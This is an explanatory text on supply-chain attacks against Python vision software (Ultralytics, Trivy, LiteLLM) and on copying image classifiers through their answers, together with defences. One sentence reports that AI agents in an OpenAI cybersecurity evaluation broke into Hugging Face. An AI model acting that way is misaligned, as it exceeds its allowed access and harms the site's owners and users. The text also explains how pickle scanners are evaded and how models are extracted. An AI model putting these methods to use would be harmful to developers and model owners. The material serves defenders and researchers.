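On the evening of 4 December, an account called openimbot proposed two changes from branches whose names contained a hidden command. The command downloaded a script that searched the build machine's memory for secrets. The attacker later deleted the script, but a company that archives public activity on GitHub had saved it. GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* identifies the script as a copy of a demonstration Khan had published.

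William Woodruff of the security firm Trail of Bits reconstructed the rest of the attack. *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (Woodruff, 2025) lists the stolen secrets, which included tokens for a bot account, the build cache and PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages.

The build cache is a store of downloaded files that the project's build machines reuse to save time. Any of the project's automated scripts could write to it, and a cache token worked for six hours, even after the machine that received it had shut down. The attacker used the token to put altered files in the cache. When the release script next built the package, it loaded those files, which added a cryptocurrency miner to the package.

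The release script was supposed to run only for Glenn Jocher, the company's chief executive. Someone using the bot account removed that condition and started a release. Version 8.3.41 reached PyPI 78 minutes after the first of the two proposals. The official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), confirms that the miner was in the PyPI files but not in the public source code, so reviewing the code on GitHub would not have revealed it.

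Jocher himself started the release of version 8.3.42 the next day, according to Snyk. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* calls it a "mitigation" release, but it also contained the miner, so anyone who updated to remove the malware installed it again. The miner was presumably still there because the build used the same cache.

Ultralytics then published two clean versions but did not revoke the stolen PyPI token. The project no longer used the token because it had switched to a safer way of publishing, but PyPI still accepted it. On 7 December the attacker used it to upload versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 without going through the build system.

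| Version | Published (UTC) | Time on PyPI | Published through | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 12 h 24 min | Build system | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 1 h | Build system | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 8 h 27 min | Old token | Sent settings and secrets to the attacker |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 h 42 min | Old token | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux |

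### How users noticed

In versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, the miner started when a program loaded a YOLO model. It mined Monero, a cryptocurrency that is hard to trace, for the attacker. A function called "safe_run" launched the miner and deleted its file from the disk once it was running.

Mining takes so much processing power that people soon noticed. Less than three hours after the release of 8.3.41, a user of Google Colab, a service for running Python on Google's computers, reported that Google had blocked their account for mining. At 05:34 the next morning, another user reported that the package on PyPI did not match the source on GitHub. At 07:50 someone reported a processor running at 100 per cent. The version was removed at 09:15. On 7 December, Khan warned publicly about the new versions at 04:00, but they remained available for another six hours.

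Some victims had never chosen to install Ultralytics but got it with other software that depends on it. Users reported the miner to the makers of ComfyUI-Impact-Pack, an add-on for a popular image generation program, and Comic-Translate, which uses YOLO to find text in comics. Many other projects also depend on Ultralytics, but only those that installed one of the four malicious versions while they were available were at risk.

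The malware in version 8.3.45 instead stole environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and tokens. As soon as a program imported the library, the malware sent them to a free web service that kept only the first 100 requests to each address. Schulz and colleagues could read those requests. The first from a Linux machine arrived 51 seconds after the release, and the address reached its limit 43 seconds later. Each run sent two requests, so the 100 requests came from about 50 runs.

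Of those 50 runs, 44 were on GitHub Actions machines that were building or testing other people's software. These machines had installed the new version automatically, before anyone could have reviewed it. Some may also have held publishing tokens for other packages.

The severity rating in OSV's advisory lists no loss of confidentiality, which does not account for version 8.3.45. The advisory also lists versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected, although Schulz and colleagues found no malware in them.

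Woodruff considered the community "very lucky" that the attack was easy to notice and relatively harmless. Malware in the same position could have copied pictures from a hospital or deleted certain cars from a detector's results without pushing a processor to 100 per cent.

### Which control would have caught which release

The table assumes that a user or the project had the control in place before 4 December.

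| Control | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
|---|---|---|
| User pins an earlier version and its hash | Blocks | Blocks |
| Project can publish only with short-lived credentials | No effect | Blocks |
| User requires a build attestation | No effect | Blocks |
| Project revokes its old token | No effect | Blocks |

**Pinning** means listing the exact version and cryptographic hash of every package in a lock file, so that the installer installs nothing else. A developer who had pinned 8.3.40 would have been safe. One who refreshed the lock file on the night of 4 December would have recorded the hash of the malicious version, and the installer would then have required that version. PyPI warns that the command "pip freeze" records version numbers without hashes. In this case the version number would have been enough, because PyPI does not let anyone replace a published file with another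 of the same name. The hash also protects people who download from a mirror or another source that allows replacements.

A stolen credential is less useful if it expires quickly. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishing system, GitHub confirms which project's script is running, and PyPI gives that script a short-lived credential. Ultralytics already used this system, so it could have deleted its old token without inconvenience. However, Trusted Publishing did not stop the release of 8.3.41, because the project's genuine script requested the credential and PyPI correctly issued it. The Nikon camera failed in much the same way when its firmware requested a signature for a forged picture.

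**Build attestations** are signed statements that a particular script built a package from a particular version of the source. Jocher said that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing", but Woodruff disagreed in a reply quoted in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024). The attestations for 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were valid, and they correctly recorded that Ultralytics' script had built those packages from the specified source. However, an attestation does not cover the contents of the build cache.

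The attestations still helped investigators. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that they immediately showed that version 8.3.41 came from the project's own build system. The malicious code therefore had to be in the source or to have entered during the build, which led investigators to the cache. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and matched no activity on GitHub, which pointed to a stolen token.

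An installer could have rejected those two automatically, but installers did not check attestations. Requiring one for every package would have been impractical, because only 9 per cent of the 360 most-downloaded packages had them in December 2024, according to Gooding. A more practical rule would be to refuse a new version without an attestation if earlier versions of the same package had one. PyPI expects this type of attack to become less effective once tools record where each package normally comes from.

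Neither short-lived credentials nor revoking the old token, the two controls in the table that were up to the project, would have stopped version 8.3.41. To stop it, Ultralytics had to keep text from outsiders out of commands that run with the project's secrets. PyPI also advises against shared caches in release builds. After the attack, Ultralytics split its publishing script into separate stages, according to NewReleases' *pypi ultralytics 8.3.48*. This can keep the publishing credential away from code that runs during the build, but the last stage still uploads whatever the build produced.

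The project could also compare each finished package with its source before release, as the user did at 05:34. This comparison is fairly easy for a package written mostly in Python, because the two sets of files should be nearly identical. ReversingLabs found the added download code by comparing one file in 8.3.41 with the same file in 8.3.40.

### Model files that run code

Developers also download trained models, and some model files can run code when they are loaded. PyTorch, which YOLO is built on, traditionally saves models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can tell Python to call any function on the machine, including one that runs system commands. Loading the file carries out the instructions, so a malicious model can take over a computer before it processes any images.

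Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, scans uploaded files for such instructions. During the Ultralytics scare, a user noticed that its scanners had flagged several YOLO models. Schulz and colleagues concluded that these were false alarms and that no malicious model was involved in the attack. The files contained getattr, an instruction that looks up part of an object by name. The YOLO models used it to find one of their own functions, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous one.

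Scanners like these typically read the instructions without running them and compare them with a list of suspicious functions. An attacker may get past the list with a harmless-looking function that calls a dangerous one. Attackers can also package the file so that PyTorch can open it but the scanner cannot. Or they can damage the file near the end, so that the scanner stops with an error, whereas Python runs the malicious instructions at the start before it reaches the damage. A list of permitted functions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks tricks that nobody has thought of yet. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used a list of permitted functions by default when it loads a file. Developers can switch it off, and some have to if a file stores a whole model instead of just its weights.

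Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores weights without any instructions for the loader to run. The file starts with the length of its header. The header lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights. Suppose the first layer of a detector has 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. The layer then has 1,728 weights of four bytes each, and the header lists its position as bytes 0 to 6,912 of the data. The loader copies those bytes into memory and never calls a function named in the file.

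However, a safetensors file needs a program to supply the model's structure and the code that turns its output into boxes around cars. For YOLO, that program is usually the Ultralytics package, so a developer who loaded safe weights with version 8.3.41 would still have started the cryptocurrency miner.

The format also doesn't protect against someone replacing one set of weights with another, but model signing does. The maker hashes every file in the model, lists the names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. A user's program recomputes the hashes and checks the signature before loading anything. The maker can sign with a long-term private key or use Sigstore, the public service behind PyPI's attestations. Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes to anyone who proves they control a particular account, and records the signature in a public log. The user has to specify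 whose signature to expect, since an attacker can validly sign a malicious model using their own account.

A signature protects a stored model, as it does an archived photograph, even if an intruder breaks into the site that stores it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into one such site, Hugging Face, according to an August report by the independent evaluator METR.

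A valid signature does not rule out a backdoor that the model learned in training, because the maker signs the finished weights, which would already contain it.

### A security scanner as the way in

In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP moved through a series of well-known projects, using each stolen token to get the next. The group began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks other software for known flaws. Thousands of projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new version. A scanner needs broad access to the machine it checks, so anyone who controls the scanner can read the secrets on that machine.

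Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that the first break-in, in late February, exploited the same risky GitHub setting as the one at Ultralytics. The setting lets a stranger's proposed change start a script with access to the project's secrets, and the attacker used it to steal a bot account's token. Aqua Security announced the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. Its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the attacker returned on 19 March with credentials that still worked.

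Projects usually use a version tag, a label attached to one state of the code, to tell GitHub which version of Trivy's script to run. Unlike a file on PyPI, a tag can be moved to different code. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code, so even projects that had pinned an old version got the malware. Projects that had pinned the hash of the code instead were safe.

Roughly the first half of the 204-line malicious script collected passwords and keys. The rest ran the genuine scan, so developers saw the results they expected. The malware encrypted the stolen data with the attacker's public key, so victims who found the bundle could not open it to see what they had lost. A camera could protect its footage in much the same way.

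LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use language models from many companies, was one of the projects that ran Trivy. The malware stole LiteLLM's PyPI token, and on 24 March the attacker published two malicious versions 13 minutes apart. The second ran whenever anyone started Python on the machine, whether or not they used LiteLLM. It also had a bug that created endless copies of a process, and a researcher investigating the resulting crash found the malware. Trend Micro notes that without this bug the theft might have gone on for days or weeks.

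Sources disagree about how long the two malicious LiteLLM versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and is the better source because PyPI runs the index. In that time, people and machines downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so nearly half of them must have been fetching the newest version rather than a pinned one. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which pins its packages, were not affected, according to a company statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

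PyPI now also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore recently released versions. A three-day cooldown, for example, would have protected users from all four malicious versions of Ultralytics and both of LiteLLM, each of which was available for less than 13 hours. Cooldowns also delay urgent security fixes, so some update tools exempt them.

If everybody observed a cooldown before installing new versions, it is unclear who would find the malware. Ordinary users raised the alarm over 8.3.41 after installing it immediately, and the malware in LiteLLM was discovered because it crashed a researcher's machine. PyPI is relying on security researchers who scan new packages, but they would also have to catch malware that causes no obvious symptoms. For now, a cooldown is a good choice for any single organisation because many others still install new versions immediately.

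The attacks continued after March and reached software that vision developers use directly. On 30 April someone published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a popular library for training neural networks. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that these versions collected developers' credentials and used them to publish more infected packages. According to an unsigned comparison on longform.social, an old, long-lived token made the attack possible, and Trusted Publishing alone would have prevented it. It contrasts this with a May attack on a package from the AI company Mistral, in which the attacker poisoned a build cache and took a short-lived credential from the genuine release script.

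LiteLLM reworked its release process after March, but an attacker got into it again. *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reported on 21 October that the company's own release system had published a version containing credential-stealing malware.

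## Copying an image classifier through its answers

A customer of an online image service can copy its vision model by sending it pictures, recording the answers, and training a new model on the pairs until it behaves like the original. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. They call the original the target model and the copy the substitute model. This can take much less access than the LiteLLM attack, in which criminals had to steal a token from the project's build system before they could publish infected versions.

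An attacker can train a copy of an image classifier on the labels it returns, instead of paying people to label thousands of pictures as a developer normally would. For example, someone copying the earlier classifier of saloons, vans and lorries could film traffic from a bridge, send the frames to the service and keep the labels. They could then sell a cheaper service, or study the copy in private to work out how to fool the original. Encryption and logins don't prevent this, because the attacker uses the service as any other customer would.

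### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

A substitute model's accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly. Its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target model, right or wrong. If the target classifies 90 of 100 test photographs correctly, a substitute with perfect fidelity gives the same 10 wrong answers, so its accuracy is also 90%.

| Target's answer | Photographs | Substitute gives the same answer | Substitute is correct |
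|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 84 | 84 |
| Wrong | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 91 |

The substitute's accuracy is 91 per cent, slightly better than the target's, but its fidelity is 86 per cent. It correctly classified seven images that the target got wrong, and each of these disagreements lowers its fidelity. Accuracy matters to a competitor who wants a working product, while fidelity matters to someone who wants to predict which vehicles a police system will misread.

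Transferability is the percentage of pictures altered to fool the substitute that also fool the target. The attacker makes small changes to each picture until the substitute misclassifies it, then tries the same picture on the target. If 20 out of 50 such pictures also fool the target, transferability is 40 per cent. Researchers rarely measure it in the same way, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of attacks on image classifiers, compared 12 papers that reported transferability. The largest change these papers allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, presumably on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white.

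### From solving equations to imitation

For simple models, an attacker can calculate the exact weights. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to do this with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the total into a probability p. With two inputs:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

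The attacker sends the inputs (0, 0) and receives a probability of 0.27. The left side is about −1, so b is −1. The inputs (1, 0) return 0.73, which makes the left side 1 and w₁ equal to 2. The inputs (0, 1) return 0.12, which makes the left side −2 and w₂ equal to −1, so the attacker has learned all three numbers in the model from three queries.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models they had trained in their own accounts on commercial services. Copying a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The model had ten classes, each with 64 weights and a constant, so there were 650 unknowns. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

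ResNet-34, a common image classifier, has about 21 million weights, far too many to recover in this way with a practical number of queries, so attackers settle for a substitute that behaves similarly. In 2019, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz presented Knockoff Nets, an attack that does not need relevant pictures. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019), the attacker starts with a network already trained on ImageNet, sends the target ordinary photographs from the web, and trains the network on the probabilities the target returns. In the original paper, a target that recognised 200 kinds of bird had an accuracy of 76.5 per cent, and its copy 68.0 per cent.

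Atli and colleagues repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. Their copy of a traffic sign reader scored 94.8 per cent, against 98.1 per cent for the target. A model that graded eye disease from pictures of the retina was harder to copy. The copy scored 53.5 per cent, against 71.1 per cent for the target.

Even a photograph of a sofa can help someone copy a bird classifier. The classifier still has to divide its probabilities among the 200 birds, and how it divides them shows which shapes and colours it associates with each. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper about a defence, cites an experiment in which destroying the pattern in the probabilities of the classes the model did not choose removed most of the benefit of learning from its outputs.

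### 540 copies of three models

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested which circumstances help an attacker who receives only labels. They trained three target models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The first, SimpleNet, has about 5 million weights and classified 91.76 per cent of the test pictures correctly. The other two were ResNet-34 networks, one trained from scratch, which scored 93.61 per cent, and one that started with weights learned from ImageNet, which scored 97.14 per cent.

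The researchers attacked each target in 180 ways, which produced 540 substitutes. They varied the substitute's design, the source of its pictures, the way the attacker chose them, and the number of queries, from 1,000 to 45,000. Some attackers had pictures from CIFAR-10 itself. Others had pictures from CINIC-10, a harder collection with the same ten classes. The rest had no photographs and used pictures made by Stable Diffusion.

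The table gives the fidelity of one type of substitute, ResNet-18, to the most accurate target. The attacker chose the pictures at random.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 pictures | CINIC-10 pictures | Artificial pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.7% | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.9% | 84.1% | 72.1% |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 70.6% |
| 20,000 | 94.1% | 89.1% | 69.2% |
| 45,000 | 95.4% | 91.8% | 74.0% |

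The CINIC-10 column is the most realistic because few attackers have the pictures that trained the target, but anyone can collect photographs of cats and lorries. But CINIC-10 is partly built from CIFAR-10, so any shared pictures that the team left in would make the results in this column look better than they should.

The substitutes in the table had also been pretrained on ImageNet. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, a SimpleNet substitute trained from scratch reached a fidelity of 48.2 per cent, against 82.7 per cent for the pretrained ResNet-18. Much of the fidelity that an attacker seems to gain from the first 1,000 queries therefore comes from pretrained weights that anyone can download for free. With 45,000 queries, the gap narrowed to 90.3 against 95.4 per cent.

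### Why accurate models are easier to copy

The next table shows what happened when each substitute had the same design as its target and learned from 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Target | Target's accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement where target was right | Agreement where target was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.8% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.6% | 93.5% | 98.4% | 21.1% |
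| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.1% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 51.4% |

The substitutes copied right answers far better than wrong ones. Someone can learn to recognise a cat from other pictures of cats, but if the target calls one blurred cat a frog, the reason may lie in some accident of its training. Fidelity is an average of the last two columns, weighted by how often the target is right and wrong. For the pre-trained ResNet-34:

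0.9714 × 0.9818 + 0.0286 × 0.5140 = 0.968

A more accurate target model makes fewer of the mistakes that are hard to copy, so copies of it score higher on fidelity. Improving a model's accuracy therefore also makes it easier for a well-equipped attacker to copy.

A copy's fidelity strongly tends to rise with the target's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits fidelity, but in one of their own tests, a ResNet-34 substitute agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95 per cent of the pictures, slightly more than SimpleNet got right. ResNet-18 substitutes trained on 45,000 artificial pictures also went against the tendency, reaching 78.8 per cent fidelity to SimpleNet, the least accurate target, and 74.0 per cent to the most accurate one.

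### Attackers without photographs

The team made the artificial pictures by giving Stable Diffusion a short description of each class. The word "airplane" kept producing the same type of aircraft in the air, while "plane" gave more variety. "Bird photo" produced birds of the same size and colour, so the team listed about thirty kinds, from cassowary to nuthatch. An attacker could do this in an afternoon, but has to know the target's classes.

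The attacker can get more from each query by choosing pictures carefully, which researchers call active learning. After training a first substitute on a small batch, the attacker looks for pictures that the substitute would classify differently if they were changed slightly. The attacker then picks a varied set of these pictures, sends it to the target and trains again. With 10,000 artificial pictures, this raised fidelity to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch from 73.4 to 78.6 per cent.

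Earlier attacks with artificial pictures usually needed millions of queries. The best label-only attack in the team's comparison reached 87.9 per cent accuracy after 8 million queries. Wang and Luan list another attack that produced a copy with only 62.73 per cent accuracy from a target with 91.93 per cent.

An attacker without real photographs also can't tell how accurate the copy is. One copy scored 97.7 per cent on artificial test pictures but only 73.8 per cent on real ones. Attackers with CINIC-10 pictures underestimated their copies' accuracy, because their own test pictures were harder than the target's.

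Amazon's image analysis service charges $0.0010 per image for naming the objects in the first million images a month, according to its price list, *Amazon Rekognition*. At that price, 1,000 queries would cost $1 and 45,000 would cost $45. Eight million would cost $6,600 if every image after the first million cost $0.0008, the next rate on the list. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the makers of one earlier attack, which used artificial pictures, put its cost on Amazon Web Services at $360,000. These sums cover only the answers, so the attacker must also pay for computing time, and the owner of a specialised medical model might charge much more per image.

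### Reasons for doubt

One result in the Atli paper supports sceptics who doubt that model extraction is a real threat. Knockoff Nets worked much less well when the target returned only a label, as the table shows.

| Target | Classes | Target's accuracy | Copy trained on probabilities | Copy trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
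| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Atli and colleagues relate the loss to the number of classes, since a label carries relatively little information when there are many classes. They describe the loss as low or zero for the last three targets, but the copy of the CIFAR-10 model lost 17.5 points. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the traffic sign copy lost less than one point with 43 classes.

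These attackers used photographs unrelated to the target's task. Oliynyk and colleagues used CINIC-10 pictures and reached a fidelity of 91.8 per cent from labels alone. Another attack in their comparison, which used 30,000 unrelated photographs and only labels, reached 83.1 per cent accuracy, compared with the target's 92.2 per cent. Atli and colleagues conclude that an attacker with suitable pictures could copy a complex model without being noticed.

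Nearly all this evidence comes from tiny pictures and few classes, which is a better reason for doubt. Of the 47 papers on attacks against image classifiers in the 2025 review, 45 included targets trained on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small grey pictures of digits and clothes. Only eight used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and none attacked a vision transformer, a newer type of model that leads on many image tasks. One attack that sends random noise works on MNIST models but fails on CIFAR-10 models. Commercial services can cover many more classes. According to Atli and colleagues, Google's returned up to 20 labels from a list of more than 10,000.

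The papers are also hard to compare with each other. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues sorted them by the kind of pictures the attacker had, the kind of answers the target gave, and whether the attacker knew the target's design. Of the 24 possible combinations, a quarter have no papers and none has more than 11. No measure of success appears in all 47 papers. It is fairly certain that someone can copy a small image classifier cheaply, but nobody has good figures for a plate reader or a model that recognises thousands of objects.

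### Giving away less in each answer

An owner can make copying harder by returning only the label, without confidence scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that attackers then needed up to 100 times as many queries for the simple models they studied. For modern classifiers, the protection depends mostly on whether the attacker has relevant pictures. Many honest users need the confidence scores. Flock Safety, for example, withholds plate readings with low confidence, and a customer who received only the text of the plate could not filter out those readings.

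Rounding the probabilities takes much less away from users but protects very little. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack using only labels. Even when rounded to two places, the earlier probabilities for the saloon and the van give the gap between their hidden scores almost exactly.

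Other defences add calculated noise to the probabilities while trying to keep the same class most probable. *DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) tested one of these, called Deception, against the Knockoff Nets attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised the copy's error from 20.4 to 24.2 per cent and left the error of the owner's model almost unchanged. On photographs of house numbers, the copy's error doubled from 9.2 to 18.4 per cent.

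The noise also affects honest users. Khaled and colleagues limited the total change in the probabilities to 0.6, which could turn 90, 5 and 5 per cent into 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The label stays the same, but a user who sends every answer below 80 per cent to a person for review would now send this one. An attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels, which the noise rarely changes.

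To stop such an attacker, the owner has to return some wrong labels. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that changed about 1 per cent of the labels, and in most cases the substitute's performance fell by no more than 1 per cent. Changing many more labels would reduce the substitute's performance further, but it would also make the service worse for paying customers.

### Detecting and limiting the queries

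Atli and colleagues built a filter that examines each picture before the target classifier answers. They trained it on pictures similar to the target's training data and on 90,000 ImageNet photographs, so that it could distinguish customers' pictures from unrelated ones an attacker might send, such as a sofa sent to a bird classifier.

| Target | Attacker's pictures caught | Honest pictures wrongly flagged |
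|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% |
| Birds | 93% | 7% |
| Everyday objects | 63% | 44% |

The filter suits a specialised service, but even a 1 per cent error rate means refusing 1,000 of every 100,000 legitimate pictures. It is useless for a service that recognises everyday objects, because an attacker's random photographs look like a customer's. It also fails if the attacker sends the same kind of pictures as customers do, such as the traffic filmed from a bridge in the case of the vehicle classifier. *T2S* (2026), a paper about watermarks, likewise identifies the difficulty of spotting malicious customers as the main weakness of defences that alter answers only for suspects.

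Other detectors track each account's behavior over time. An attacker can spread 45,000 queries over 50 accounts, so that each sends only 900. Attackers already do this to language models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic of large campaigns that used many accounts to copy the reasoning and coding skills of Anthropic's models.

Diao and colleagues propose a defence for models that generate pictures or text. Such a model starts from random numbers, so it can give many different answers to the same request. In the simplest version, every account gets the same sequence of random numbers, so the tenth request from one account uses the same numbers as the tenth request from any other. An attacker who makes 900 requests from each of 50 accounts then gets only 900 different answers, each 50 times, while a person with one account notices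 nothing. An ordinary classifier has no randomness for the owner to control, because it gives the same answer to the same picture every time.

A limit on queries slows an attacker. An account allowed 1,000 pictures a day would need 45 days to send 45,000, though 50 such accounts could send them in less than a day. Honest customers may also need far more than 1,000 queries a day. The stolen Flock camera generated about 76,000 images on an average day, enough to use up 45,000 queries in about 14 hours. A service that wants to keep a customer with such a camera can't set the limit low enough to stop the attacker.

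Atli and colleagues also consider charging each new customer in advance for more than 100,000 queries. At Amazon's rate, this would cost at least $100 per account, or $5,000 for 50 accounts. That might deter someone who expected to pay $45, but it would drive away small customers.

### Training a model to resist copying

DivQAT, the method that Khaled and colleagues propose, changes the model itself. It is meant for phones and cameras, where developers often store each weight in fewer bits to save memory and power. This is called quantisation, and it usually involves some further training. DivQAT adds a second goal to that training:

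loss = classification loss − α × divergence from the original model

The divergence is zero if the smaller model gives the same probabilities as the original, and grows as their probabilities differ more. Training minimises the loss, so subtracting the divergence rewards the smaller model for giving different probabilities. The developer sets α to weight this difference against correct answers. The team hoped that an attacker would learn less from these distorted probabilities.

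The next table compares error rates after ordinary quantisation and after DivQAT. The copies come from Knockoff Nets, the strongest of the three attacks in the study.

| Pictures | Owner's error, ordinary | Owner's error, DivQAT | Copy's error, ordinary | Copy's error, DivQAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 20.0% | 20.4% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.3% | 42.4% | 58.5% | 65.3% |
| Traffic signs | 7.2% | 6.9% | 50.2% | 52.0% |
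| House numbers | 5.8% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 21.0% |

Khaled and colleagues describe the owner's loss of accuracy as minor, at most 3.66 points, but they compare DivQAT with the original, unquantised model. A developer choosing between two ways of quantising a model needs to compare those two. On CIFAR-10, the owner then loses 4.5 points of accuracy and the thief only 3.1. The trade-off is much better for house numbers. Deception did slightly more damage to the CIFAR-10 copy and barely reduced the owner's accuracy.

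The two methods work better together. When they were combined, apparently with DivQAT at a gentler setting, the owner's model had an error of 16.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and the copy had an error of 26.9 per cent. DivQAT was also very effective against two attacks that generate their own pictures, because these rely on the target's probabilities to decide what to generate next. One had copied the house number model with an error of 6.6 per cent, and DivQAT raised this to 84.1 per cent. But that attack used 20 million queries, and an attacker could switch to Knockoff Nets. The team concedes that DivQAT may not work against attackers who use only labels.

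### Proving a theft afterwards

A model watermark is a hidden pattern in the model's answers that lets the owner recognise a copy. In a scheme called DAWN, the service deliberately gives a false answer to a small share of queries and records which ones. Suppose it does this for one picture in 500. An attacker who sends 45,000 pictures then trains the substitute on about 90 false answers. If the attacker later sells access to the substitute, the owner can send it the same 90 pictures and count how many of the false answers it gives. An independently trained model might give a few of them by chance, but it would not give 60.

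Honest users of such a service also receive a false answer once in 500 queries. Atli and colleagues accept that this would be unacceptable in some uses, such as detecting malware, and a hospital would surely object too. The owner has to query the substitute to test it, so an attacker can avoid the test by using the substitute privately. The attacker might also label new pictures with the first substitute and train a second one on them, hoping that it will repeat fewer of the false answers.

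Researchers are still trying to make watermarks more reliable. *T2S* presents a watermark intended to survive extraction. *CREDIT* (2026) proposes a certified test of ownership and evaluates it against attackers who imitate the target's probabilities and attackers who send random pictures.

A successful test proves where a model came from but does not slow the copying. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a comparison of defences for language models, therefore scores proof of origin and resistance to copying separately. Proof may also be of limited use to the owner. Oliynyk and colleagues write in the review that the law currently protects models as trade secrets, so an owner cannot enforce ownership once a model has leaked. If that is right, a watermark is most useful where the attacker also broke a contract, for example by copying a model after accepting terms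 that forbid it.

### Taking the model without asking it anything

A model that runs on a phone or camera is stored as a file on that device. ResNet-34's 21 million weights take about 84 megabytes at four bytes each, or 21 megabytes at one byte each. Anyone who can read the device's storage can copy the file in seconds and get a model with 100 per cent fidelity. Hackers copied the footage on the stolen Flock camera in the same way.

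Even if the owner of the device can't get the model file, they can query the model without paying, and the maker sees none of the queries, so query limits and detectors on a server don't help. Some defences that add noise need too much computation for a small device. Ordinary quantisation gives little protection. In the DivQAT experiments, the copy of a quantised CIFAR-10 model had almost the same error rate as the copy of the unquantised one.

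If an attacker has the device, encrypting the model file protects it only if the key is safe, which requires the secure hardware and verified boot described earlier for Flock's cameras. The camera needs the weights for every picture it classifies, so it has to decrypt them into memory, where an attacker who controls the software can read them. Because the camera itself needs the weights, the model can't be encrypted so that only a distant server can open it, which was the better solution for footage.

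Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the device's software cannot read. If a vision model runs there, its weights never appear in ordinary memory. These areas are often too small or slow for a whole model, so a developer may protect only some of its layers. An attacker could then copy the exposed layers and train replacements for the hidden ones on the model's answers, which is easier than training a copy of the whole model that way.

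Hardware also leaks information while it runs a model. The review by Oliynyk and colleagues mentions attacks that measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and others that use timing or traces left in a processor's cache. For example, a large layer takes longer to run than a small one, so the timing of the signal can reveal the model's design.

Recovering the weights takes more work. Suppose a weight is stored in eight bits, so it has 256 possible values. The attacker feeds the device many known pictures and records its power use each time. For each of the 256 values, the attacker predicts how the power use should vary from picture to picture. The value whose predictions best fit the recordings is probably the right one. The attacker then has to repeat this for millions of weights.

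Learning only a model's design may not help an attacker much. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 substitute with 1,000 pictures copied both ResNet-34 targets better than a ResNet-34 substitute did. Designers can make power readings less useful by adding random operations, but this reduces speed and battery life and does not prevent copying through answers.

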